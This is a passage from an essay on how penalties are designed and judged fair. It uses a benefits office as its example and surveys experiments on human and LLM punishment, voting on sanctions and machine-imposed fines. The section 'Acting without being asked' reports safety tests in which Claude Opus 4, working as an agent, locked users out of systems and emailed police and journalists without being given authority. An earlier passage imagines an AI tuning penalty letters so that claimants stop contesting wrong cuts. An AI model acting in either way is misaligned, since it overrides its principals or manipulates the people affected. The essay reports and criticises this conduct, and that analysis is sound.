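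The second doubt is weaker in a benefits office. Few people grow up believing that they must report a change of income within ten days, so the rule's authority depends more on how the office behaves. The first doubt applies in full, since a well-written letter won't make a claimant trust this office after 20 years of dealing with unhelpful ones.

Nagin and Telep want the police to treat people fairly because they think fair treatment has social value whether or not it reduces crime. That value is a safer basis for a norm about sanctions than compliance is, because an office that used fair process only to get compliance could drop it as soon as something else worked better.

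An AI system could also make an unfair process seem fair. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics which help the police win compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as testing. Tyler and colleagues also acknowledge that people who accept an authority as legitimate will sometimes follow its orders to harm others. An AI system that writes penalty letters could try thousands of wordings and keep the one that produces the fewest appeals. That letter might explain the penalty well, or it might equally make claimants feel so well listened to that they don't contest a cut that is wrong.

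### Giving reasons and being overruled

Courts rely on written reasons and a second decision maker, two safeguards that an office could easily copy. In *Scrutinizing Punishment Institutions*, Lewisch, Ottone and Ponzano (2025) tested both with 319 students in northern Italy. Every player started with 200 tokens. One could steal 50 from another, and a third player decided in advance how to respond to a theft. The third player could pay 10 tokens to take 100 from the thief, which left thief and victim equal, or 150, which left the thief poorer than the victim.

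Some punishers had to write down their reasons, whether they punished or not. Others knew that a reviewer would see their decision and could replace it. Confirming the decision cost the reviewer nothing, while changing it cost the reviewer 10 tokens and the punisher 20. In a fourth group, the reviewer also read the punisher's reasons.

| | Punishers who chose to punish | Thefts punished in the end |
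|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Written reasons | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Reviewer | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Reasons and reviewer | 29.5% | 34.1% |

The reviewer had the clearest effect. Reviewers overturned nine of 45 decisions, each time replacing no punishment with a harsh one. The effect of reasons is less certain, because the difference between 21.4% and 31.0% is only four people out of 42. That difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics. Most people who punished wrote about fairness, and most who didn't wrote about saving their own money.

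With both safeguards in place, reviewers confirmed 42 of 44 decisions. Punishers had to give written reasons, a requirement meant to make them think. But some used those reasons to talk the reviewer out of stepping in, arguing that leaving the thief alone would save them both money. An LLM can write a persuasive justification for any penalty, so an official who reads its reasons before checking the case may be easier to win over than one who reads the case first.

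Both safeguards usually protect the accused, but here they made punishment more common because of the experiment's design. Everyone knew who had stolen, so a punisher could err only by being too lenient or too harsh, and since punishers chose no penalty about seven times in ten, reviewers mostly saw leniency. In a benefits office the facts are often in dispute, and a reviewer who checks them may find that a claimant's supposedly late form arrived on time. Lewisch and colleagues also made review automatic and kept the reasons from the thief. A claimant has to know that they can appeal and find the energy to do so, and needs the reasons to contest them.

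Neither safeguard reduced theft. Players got no feedback between rounds, so thieves had no way to learn that punishment had become more likely.

### Rules made by the people they bind

So far in this section, fair process has meant applying someone else's rules decently. In her field studies, Elinor Ostrom looked at people who wrote their own. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that share a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation canal, including Swiss and Japanese villages that had managed their commons for centuries. The systems that lasted shared several features. Most of the people bound by the rules could take part in changing them. The people who watched for violations were users themselves or answered to the users. Sanctions were graduated, so a first offender usually received a light penalty.

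Ostrom thought a low first penalty made sense because even people who mean to comply will sometimes be desperate. A farmer who takes water out of turn in a drought needs a reminder that the neighbours have noticed. A heavy fine might turn that farmer against the water-sharing arrangement. The neighbours can see the field, so they can also tell a desperate farmer from a greedy one.

The benefits office's AI-written schedule, which goes from a warning to a 5% cut, a 20% cut and then suspension, resembles these sanctions only in its escalating steps. Claimants had no part in writing it, and the system that counts their late reports has no information about their circumstances. The case studies don't show how well graduated sanctions work without the other features, because the communities that used them usually had those features too.

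In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which people chose before each round between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group whose members could not. Most began in the group without sanctions. As free riding spread there, they moved, until almost everyone was in the group with sanctions and contributing heavily. *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Marcin, Robalo and Tausch, 2016) cites several later experiments in which people also came to favour punishment only after trying to cooperate without it. An office that asks claimants about penalties before anyone has seen the problem may therefore get a different answer from one that asks a year later.

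However, the people who switched groups could go back if they disliked the sanctions, but a benefits claimant can't take their claim to a rival office.

### Does the vote itself matter?

Groups that choose a penalty tend to cooperate more than groups that have one forced on them, as Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld first reported in 2006. There are at least three possible reasons. Groups that vote for penalties may contain more cooperative people. The vote may reassure members that the others intend to cooperate. Or people may be more willing to follow a rule because they had a say in it.

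In 2010, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman found a way to isolate the third reason. Their groups voted on whether to add a penalty for failing to cooperate. A computer then decided at random whether the vote would count and, if it didn't, picked the rule at random. Some groups that voted for the penalty therefore got it through their vote, while others got it from the computer. Members of both kinds of group wanted the penalty and faced it, but those whose vote had counted cooperated more. Marcin and colleagues note that two later studies using the same method found the effect again.

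The size of the penalty was fixed in these experiments, but Marcin and colleagues used a similar method in which a fourth player set it for a group of three. Each of the three had 70 points a round to keep or contribute. Contributing returned 42 points to the contributor, so a player gained 28 by keeping the points instead. At the start, the fourth player set how many points each free rider would lose if one, two or three people kept their points, and this schedule applied for 20 rounds. A free rider could lose at most 27 points, one less than the gain from keeping them. No schedule could therefore make contributing the better choice for a purely selfish player, so any penalty that worked had to do so partly by expressing disapproval.

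Penalty schedules averaged 40.2% of the maximum (about 11 points) in groups where the computer had imposed the penalties, compared with 14.4% (about 4 points) in groups whose own vote had introduced them. The milder penalties also did more per point to get free riders to contribute. Contributions started higher in the groups whose vote had counted, but the other groups gradually overtook them because their schedules were harsher. Over the whole game, the two kinds of group did equally well.

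The groups that had voted reached the same total with penalties about a third as large. A manager who cares only about the total could still conclude that a vote is a waste of time, but smaller penalties matter a great deal to anyone who is penalised by mistake. Marcin's players could not be penalised by mistake, because the computer recorded who had contributed. In the benefits office, where mistakes can happen, cutting every penalty by two-thirds would cut an innocent claimant's expected loss by two-thirds.

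Part of this gain came from the people who set the penalties, who knew how the group had voted and whether the vote had counted, and chose lighter penalties when it had. An AI system that drafts a schedule of penalties won't make them lighter for that reason unless somebody tells it about the vote and asks for a lower figure.

Voting also takes effort. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had 76 groups of five play 25 rounds of a public goods game in which each player had 10 units per round. In most groups, members voted each round on whether the proceeds should go to above-average contributors, to below-average contributors or to everyone equally. The vote divides a reward rather than imposing a sanction, but a free rider who gets no share still loses money.

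Players contributed 3.88 units on average without voting and 6.99 when voting was free. When a vote cost 3 units, they contributed 5.12 and abstained 40% of the time, compared with 2.4% when voting was free. Those who still voted mostly kept rewarding contributors, and the abstainers benefited from those votes without paying. The comparison with the groups that never voted can't show that voting itself helped, because the votes also gave people a financial reason to contribute. The comparison between free and costly votes is more useful to an office. If claimants must read 60 pages and attend a meeting on a weekday morning to comment on a penalty schedule, the office will hear from very few of them.

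In all of these experiments, the people who voted for a penalty were the ones who might have to pay it, which is often not the case outside the laboratory. Marcin and colleagues mention research suggesting that elections lead American prosecutors to aim for higher conviction rates, and most voters don't expect to be prosecuted. If taxpayers voted on penalties for benefit claimants, the result would be weak evidence of whether claimants accept them. A vote among claimants would be closer to the experiments, though the office would still need to limit penalties to protect the minority who lose the vote.

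### What software can provide and what needs a listener

Neutrality is the easiest of Tyler's four elements for a machine-designed sanction to satisfy, because software can apply one published schedule to everybody and record every departure from it. That makes the sanctions consistent, but neutrality also requires deciding on the facts. A system that scores claimants by their resemblance to past offenders does not meet that requirement, even if it scores everybody the same way.

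Software can do much of what people recognize as respectful. It can write to a claimant in plain words and in their own language, and it doesn't get irritable after a long day. In the three-city trial, the biggest difference between the trained officers and the others was that the trained officers were disrespectful less often, which suggests that avoiding insults is a realistic goal. Courtesy may still mean less to people from a program than from a caseworker, who has to make an effort.

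An AI system has no motives of its own for a claimant to trust, so people will judge the motives of the organisation behind it. Whether the office keeps the fines will probably matter more than anything the system writes, given how strongly players reacted to a punisher's 5-cent bonus. With or without AI, the office can earn more trust by publishing its mistakes and quickly repaying the people affected.

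Voice is the hardest part of fair process to provide. An AI system can take a statement at any hour, ask sensible questions about it and pass it on. Judging by the experiment with the undergraduates, that may be enough to make people feel they had their say. But Thibaut and Walker's process control also lets the parties decide what counts as relevant evidence. A form with six permitted reasons for lateness leaves that decision to whoever designed the form.

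The four claimants who reported on day 19 need different things from a listener. A good system could handle the one who was in hospital, because illness is a common excuse and a discharge letter proves it. The one who misread the deadline needs somebody who can judge whether the mistake was reasonable and cancel the cut if it was. The one who hid a job may want a hearing mainly to delay the penalty, which is a drawback of giving everybody a hearing. The claimant who thinks the office has no right to the information is objecting to the rule itself, and a caseworker who can waive the cut doesn't resolve that. The objection has to reach people who can change the rule and are willing to answer it.

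## How AI systems punish when they are given the choice

In 2022 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained an AI system to write a rule for sharing money among the players of a game. Its only goal was to win the players' votes. The experiment, described in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), comes close to testing AI sanction design directly, because the rule determined what free riders lost and real people played under it for money. It belongs to an earlier period of AI, though. The system was a neural network built for that one game and, unlike an LLM, could not have explained its rule.

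### A rule trained to win votes

The game is a ten-round version of the four-player public goods game described earlier, with the same multiplier of 1.6. In this version, one player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. A "referee" then divides the pot by a rule that the players have to work out from experience.

The researchers compared the AI system's rule with three others, each matching a familiar position in political philosophy. Suppose a player with 10 coins contributes 5, and three players with 2 coins each contribute everything. The 11 coins in the pot become 17.6, which the three rules divide as follows.

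| Rule | Basis for dividing the pot | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares reward free riding. The libertarian rule removes that temptation, since everyone gets back 1.6 coins for each coin they put in, but it leaves the rich player far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player has little reason to contribute, because they get back only 6.4 coins for 10 even if all four players put in everything. In the experiments, rich players held back coins under this rule, which left less for everyone.

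Training the system on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers first collected about 4,000 records of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed and voted. The AI system then tried rules on these virtual players and adjusted the rules by trial and error to win more votes. Next, new human players played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to play again. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

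The winning rule was broadly liberal egalitarian but much harder on free riders, returning almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. Players saw what the referee gave each of them next to what an equal split would have given, so free riders could see how much they had lost. The loss would have looked like a sanction to them, even though the referee only divided the pot and never took coins from anyone's private account.

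The threshold depended on what people had. A player with 2 coins could meet it with 1, while a player with 10 needed 5. A fixed $50 penalty for late reporting, by contrast, takes a larger share from people with less money. But the system had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not begin with a warning. Someone who held back once by mistake lost as much in that round as someone who always held back.

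| Rival to the AI system's rule | Players who voted for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The margin over the liberal egalitarian rule was narrow, and it disappeared in the most unequal groups, where the AI system's rule got 47.4%.

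One system was trained on self-interested virtual players, who were like the offenders in Becker's model. When players started with unequal sums, this system paid mainly the three poorer players. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poorer ones ended up worse off too. When everyone started with the same sum, the two systems' rules were about equally popular. A designer that assumes pure self-interest may therefore do well when people start out equal but badly when they don't.

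The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were more reluctant than the AI system to leave the rich player with little, and they gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The AI system's result is a success for machine design, but the referees had far less practice than the system. A legislature or a benefits office would also have more relevant experience than these referees did.

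### What a majority leaves out

The system's only objective was to win votes. In a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, it could have pleased the three poorer voters by taking everything from the rich one. The rich player was protected by being able to stop contributing, which would shrink the pot for everyone.

A minority with nothing to withhold lacks this protection. Suppose a similar system designed penalties to win the votes of benefit claimants, most of whom are healthy and report on time. It could heavily penalise late reports from people in hospital without losing many votes, because most claimants would never face those penalties and might not notice them.

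Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the system's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the rich one. With penalties, however, the people who expect to be punished are usually a minority and often poor. The researchers see their method as a way to develop policies that elected people could then choose whether to use, and say they are not recommending "AI government".

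In a 2025 follow-up study in *Nature Communications*, Koster and colleagues had players receive money from a common fund and choose how much to return. The new system temporarily gave less to players who returned too little, and it was more generous when the fund was healthy. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, which players preferred to the system itself. This is encouraging for any office that wants a machine's help, because it suggests that people can turn the useful part of a machine's design into a rule they can explain.

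### When punishing is the only tool

A manager who wants a penalty schedule today would probably ask an LLM, which nobody has trained to win claimants' votes. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how four LLMs behave as third-party punishers. In its game, one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can accept the division or give up points to wipe out everything the first player kept. The number of points required to punish varies from 0 to 9.

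Researchers ran GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 under a total of 4,068 personas and compared them with 1,017 people. All four models punished more often than people did. The estimated odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. The personas all came from four models, so the study is narrower than their number suggests.

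People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high up to 20–10. The price also affected the models' punishment less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

A player who keeps 16 points, one more than an equal share, loses all 16. That is hard to reconcile with proportionality, and a benefits office would not want a system that punishes someone for filing a form one day late as harshly as for hiding a job. But the game offered no smaller penalty. The results show that these models were quick to punish, but not whether they would have chosen a mild penalty for a mild wrong if they could.

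The price of punishing had little effect on the models' choices, which is easier to explain because an LLM has no points to lose and the price is only a number in its instructions. Officials don't pay for penalties out of their own pockets either. The experiment did not measure whether the harm to the person punished had equally little effect, which would be more worrying.

A second experiment left out a step in which punishers rated their own emotions on two scales. Both people and models punished more when they had to give the ratings, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. A question that had nothing to do with the offence therefore changed the penalty, whatever such ratings mean when an LLM produces them. A caseworker who first asks a chatbot how outrageous a claimant's behaviour was could get a harsher recommendation.

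Other similar tests had milder results. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar game, with 54 people for comparison, and found that models did respond to both the degree of unfairness and the cost of punishing. The models were from the same period as Liu's, and two of them, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were used in both studies. The switch-like pattern may therefore depend on details of the instructions.

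### When rewards are possible too

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a wider choice than Liu's models had, which could only punish or do nothing. They adapted Gürerk's 2006 experiment, in which people moved between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In the group with sanctions, each player received 20 extra tokens a round and could spend them to punish or reward other members. Each token spent took three tokens from another member or gave that member one.

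| Players | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---|
| People in the 2006 experiment | 1.66 | Close to none by the end |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0% |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning effort) | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Yet in Liu's game, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had been much more punitive than people. The same model can therefore be harsh or lenient, depending on the options it has.

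Nobody free rode in the first four groups of models, so there was little to punish, which explains part of the difference. But the o1-mini groups had many free riders and still gave out more rewards than punishments.

Rewards didn't seem to hold the successful groups back. The Llama groups contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the people in the original experiment. However, copies of one cooperative model are easier to govern than the varied people a benefits office serves. In practice, a manager who asks a chatbot for "a penalty" has already ruled out the reminder or small bonus it might have suggested if asked how to get more reports in on time.

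### Punishing contributors

Punishers can err by punishing the wrong people as well as by punishing too often. Herrmann's study of 16 cities found that some people penalise high contributors. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same game with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

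Models at three of the six sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) gave more punishment to players who contributed more, roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points more for each extra token in the pot. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters showed almost no pattern. The largest model punished low contributors more, as most people would want.

Revenge doesn't fit the models' punishment of high contributors, though it is the main explanation when people do the same. How much a model was punished in one round had almost no connection with how much it punished others in the next. At two of the sizes, the models punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. They may have been reacting to whichever number stood out.

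Teo treats the finding as secondary and in need of replication. Its direction changed with the size of the model and the wording of the instructions. The program that read the models' answers also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so the models may have punished more than the data show. The possibility is still worth checking, because an office that wants to keep claimants' records on its own computers may well choose a small open model. The office can check with little effort by giving the model some cases in which the claimant did everything right and seeing whether it proposes a penalty for any of them.

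In these games, the models' final contributions were also between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it, whereas people's are about 12 tokens higher. An official who tests a penalty on simulated citizens before using it on real ones could therefore reject a penalty that works. With other models, the official might instead adopt one that doesn't.

Refusing to help someone because of their bad reputation is a common, milder sanction. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models to judge people who had helped someone or refused. Nearly all the models approved of helping a person of good reputation and disapproved of refusing. Some disapproved of any refusal, while others thought it justified to refuse someone of bad reputation. Llama 3.3 70B went furthest and tended to disapprove of anyone who helped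 such a person, which puts pressure on everybody to join in the sanction.

The researchers then simulated populations that judged one another by these standards. Llama's standard produced the most cooperation when everyone shared one opinion of each person, and almost none when opinions differed. Under such a strict standard, one mistaken opinion can spread, because people who help someone wrongly condemned lose their own good reputation. Nearly all the models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, though less than with the situation. If AI agents helped enforce norms by refusing to deal with wrongdoers, as Hadfield proposes, who got shunned and whether that did any good would depend partly on which company's model most agents used.

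### Expecting more punishment than people do

Hadfield's agents would also have to predict how a community responds to wrongdoing. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Beyond Right and Wrong* with 450 everyday violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. They asked 871 Americans what close friends and relatives, acquaintances, and strangers would and should do about each violation. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and staying away. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

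People expected considerable restraint. Doing nothing made up 22% of their answers for friends and relatives, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35% for friends and relatives to 8% for strangers. This fits the earlier point about standing.

The models predicted more action than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The smaller open models exaggerated most, while the three leading models correctly predicted that strangers often do nothing. Harsher moral judgement does not explain the leading models' exaggeration, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the violations about as wrong as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them less wrong.

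The models were predicting how ordinary observers would act, and a model that predicts punishment may not recommend it. The people in the study were also making predictions, and Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much others enforce norms. If the participants did so here, the models' predictions are further from actual behaviour than from the participants' answers. The study covers only American norms.

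Even so, the error could affect everyday decisions about sanctions. For example, a manager may ask an LLM how the public would expect the office to treat late reports. If the answer overstates the public's wish for punishment, the manager will set penalties too high and believe the public wanted them. Asking 200 members of the public would be a better way to find out.

### Judges and sentences

Games leave out the law, so some researchers have given LLMs the work of criminal courts. For example, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. In different versions of the case, the defendant seemed either sympathetic, showing regret for the war, or unsympathetic, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The only decision was whether to uphold or reverse, so the experiment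 tests how LLMs handle legal rules but not how they choose a sentence.

GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times. It generally followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character. When the ruling supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Law students in another version of the experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

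Posner and Saran conclude from this resemblance to students that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because nobody thinks students judge better than judges do. I don't find this convincing. Students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore a defendant's charm. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant who lost because of it could not have contested it. Three of the 31 judges also gave reasons that supported the opposite decision. However, the judges had only an hour, and so few saw each version of the case that the comparison is rough.

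Posner and Saran argue more convincingly that judges sometimes need to depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. The benefits office's rule allows ten days and lists no exceptions, so a system that decides like GPT-4o might well cut the payment of the claimant who was in hospital. Telling the system to be humane may not be enough to prevent this. When the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account, its decisions still showed no sign of sympathy.

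Choosing the length of a sentence is closer to sanction design. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked for sentences. They then changed one fact that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age, and asked again. They made 177,100 versions of the facts from 1,100 court documents and 65 such factors.

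On average, the models' sentence changed for more than 15% of the documents after such a change, even with the models' randomness set to the minimum. At that setting, 14 of 15 models showed more statistically significant biases than chance would explain. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, women usually got shorter sentences. People registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. The audit focuses more on how many factors affected sentences than on the size of each effect, so some of these biases may add only days to a sentence.

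The models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so some of the models' sentences must have been several times too long.

The more closely a model's sentences matched those of real courts, the more biased it was. This supports Thomsen's objection to training sentencing systems on past decisions, since a system that imitates courts well will also reproduce their prejudices. Newer and larger models were not fairer. Most of the 16 were small or medium-sized models that answer without extended reasoning, but a reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better.

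### Acting without being asked

In all of these tests somebody asked the model for a decision, but developers have also found models taking action against people without being asked. Anthropic published an example in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests. In some of the tests, the model worked as an agent with access to a command line and came across evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When its instructions also told it to act boldly or take initiative, it often took drastic action, such as locking the users out of systems or emailing the police and journalists. In one scenario it reported apparent fraud in a drug trial to US regulators.

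The testers had invented the evidence and encouraged bold action, so these results don't show how often a model would do this at work. Anthropic said earlier models had behaved the same way, though less readily, and warned that the model could act on incomplete or misleading information.

Locking somebody out of their files is a sanction, and in these tests one system detected the breach, chose the penalty and carried it out. Nobody had given it that authority, and the users had no chance to explain. An agent that handles a benefits office's correspondence could find what look like a claimant's undeclared wages and freeze the claim, when the wages belonged to someone else with the same name. Good judgement in the model would reduce this risk, but it is more reliable to give the agent no access to the payment system and one person to report its suspicions to.

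### From role-play to advice

None of these experiments asked an LLM to draft a penalty schedule for a real authority, as the benefits manager did. Most cast the model as an observer with 10 points, a player with 20 tokens or a judge at an international tribunal. For several reasons, its behaviour in such a role may not predict the advice it would give.

The role a model is given affects its answer. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess a war crimes ruling as a legal scholar rather than decide the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character began to make a difference. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards condemning every refusal to help, whatever the other person's reputation. A benefits office's instructions would differ from those in any of the experiments, and nobody can say in advance whether they would make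 the penalties harsher or more lenient.

LLMs' training data also commonly includes descriptions of public goods experiments and the finding that people punish free riders. A model that punishes in such a game may be reproducing what it has read. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this by asking for emotional ratings in numbers instead of words, but they still used a standard game. When asked about late income reports, a model draws on different texts, including real penalty schedules and criticism of them.

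A player in a game also knows everything that matters, whereas an adviser can ask for more information. A model advising on the four claimants who reported on day 19 might first ask why each was late. The games don't allow such questions, so they may make LLMs look cruder than they would be in use. The sentencing audit is probably the best guide of these studies, because it used real case files and required a penalty of a particular size.

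The results also age quickly.

| Study | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o3-mini, Llama 3.3 |
| Pires and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5 |
| Posner and Saran | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Rai and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |

By December 2026 developers had released newer models than any of these. Posner and Saran reran their experiment on six models besides GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro still ignored the defendant's character, but a few of the others were influenced by it, and in one run Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. Results varied enough between models that an office can't assume a test of last year's model applies to this year's.

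An office can avoid most of these problems by testing the advice it means to use. It could give the model 100 old cases, some trivial and some serious, and allow it to recommend no penalty. If the recommended penalties don't rise with the seriousness of the breach, the model has the fault that Liu and colleagues found. The office could then change only the claimant's name or sex, as in the sentencing audit, and check whether the penalty changes. It would have to repeat both tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

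## How people respond to being punished by a machine

A penalty that seems sensible can still fail if people resent it, ignore it or hide more of what they do. Their reaction may depend partly on who imposes the penalty, so economists and psychologists have compared how people respond to similar decisions from a person and from a machine.

### Choosing a punisher

Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, let rule breakers choose who would punish them. In each of 20 rounds of a public goods game, four players received 200 points each, and the rule was to contribute all of them. A fifth player acted as an observer. Players who contributed less than 200 points chose whether the computer or the observer would fine them. There were three versions of the game:

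- One known rule: both punishers had to follow the same table, which might, for example, take 95 points from a player who had contributed 100.
- Two possible rules: a second table took 55 points more. The computer picked one of the two tables at random, while the observer chose between them.
- An unknown rule: players knew only that they would lose some points.

When the severity of the fine was uncertain, players who had withheld a lot preferred the computer, perhaps because they expected the human observer to disapprove of them. The computer was equally likely to fine a player who had contributed 100 points either 95 or 150, so it was the better bet for anyone who thought an observer would probably choose 150. People can therefore prefer machine punishment because they expect a human to be harsh with them, perhaps with good reason.

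Players thought fines from the computer and the observer were about equally fair, except that in the version with two possible rules, they rated the lighter fine as fairer when the observer had chosen it than when the computer had drawn it. This difference didn't appear in the other two versions, where players couldn't see that the observer had passed over a harsher fine. A heavy fine also seemed less fair when the observer had chosen it than when the known rule required it, so players were apparently judging the choice as well as the amount.

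At the benefits office, a caseworker who waives a 5% cut may earn goodwill that software would not earn by waiving the same cut. But a claimant whose cut isn't waived may resent it more when a caseworker made the decision, because the caseworker could have been kinder.

The observers were usually reluctant to let the computer punish for them, but less so when they could not choose the size of the fine. Officials might be willing to let a machine do the arithmetic but want to keep the decisions that call for judgement. But the stakes in the experiment were low. The gap between the two tables was worth about €2, and the researchers paid players for only one round.

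### When the records contain errors

The computer in that game always had an accurate record of what each player had contributed. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2023), in *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice*, studied what people choose when such records are unreliable. Groups of five students in Hangzhou, China, played a game in which each player either kept 20 points or contributed all of them. Keeping the points left a player 12 points better off than contributing them. After trying two ways of dealing with free riders, each group voted four times on which to use.

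In the first system, a member could punish another by paying 1 point to take away 4. In the second, each member paid 3 points a round for a computer to take 16 points from everyone its records showed as a free rider. In some groups, each report had a 10% chance of being wrong, showing a contributor as a free rider or the reverse. *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (2017), an earlier working paper on the experiment, reports the votes.

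| Where the errors were | Groups that chose the computer |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | About 50% |
| Only in reports to peers | More than 90% |
| Only in reports to the computer | About 30% |
| In both | About 70% |

Groups avoided whichever system had the worse information. Support for the computer also rose, from 50% to 70%, when both systems made equally many errors, which is harder to explain. That increase was statistically significant in only one of the four votes, but a similar one appeared in a second set of groups, whose members could contribute part of their points.

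Errors lowered earnings by about 20% under peer punishment and 12% under the computer, which explains some of the differences in voting. But Markussen and colleagues estimate that about half of those differences remained after they took earlier earnings into account. They think that people dislike punishing someone who may be innocent, and that being wrongly punished by a fellow member, who could have held back, feels like a betrayal. They didn't measure either feeling directly, but they found that contributors punished apparent free riders about a third less when the reports could be wrong, although this was clear only in the rounds before voting began.

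The losses below, based on the working paper's figures, show how the two systems treated the innocent and the guilty when reports were unreliable. They exclude the computer's fee and what peers spent on punishing.

| | Peer punishment | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a free rider per round | About 8.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Average loss of a contributor per round | About 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
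| Contributors penalised | 22% | 10% |

By the deterrence formula, free riding becomes unprofitable when a free rider expects to lose at least 12 points more than a contributor. The difference was 12.8 points under the computer and only 6.8 under peer punishment, so only the computer made free riding unprofitable. Contributors lost about the same number of points on average under both systems, but the computer penalised fewer of them. This is good evidence for letting software apply a fixed rule, at least when the alternative is peers fining one another on bad information.

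The computer did well partly because the researchers had chosen its 16-point fine with the error rate in mind. The fine would have been too small if more than 12.5% of the computer's reports had been wrong. The errors were also random, so the wrongful fines were spread over everybody. In a benefits office, mistakes are more likely to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a claimant with irregular wages whose income looks suspicious every month. The groups also could not choose a human official who applied the same rule, so their votes don't show that they preferred a machine to an official. They may just have wanted to stop punishing one another.

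Removing people's scruples also has a drawback. A group member who suspected that a report was wrong could decline to act on it, whereas the computer fined everybody on its list. That reluctance did little good in this game because the players had no way to investigate a doubtful report, but it could do more good in a caseworker, who can telephone the claimant to check.

### Whether machines deter

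A claimant might take a threat less seriously when it comes from software. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, using a 20-round public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. They told some players that their three partners were machines. Every partner was actually a person, so any difference in behaviour came from what the players believed.

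Without punishments or rewards, players who thought they were playing with machines contributed an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens a round than those who thought they were playing with people. The option to punish raised contributions by about the same amount in both groups, so the gap remained. Players punished in only 2% to 4% of possible cases, so most of the effect must have come from the threat of punishment. The gap disappeared only when players could reward as well as punish. Makovi and colleagues had not predicted this and describe their explanation for it as exploratory.

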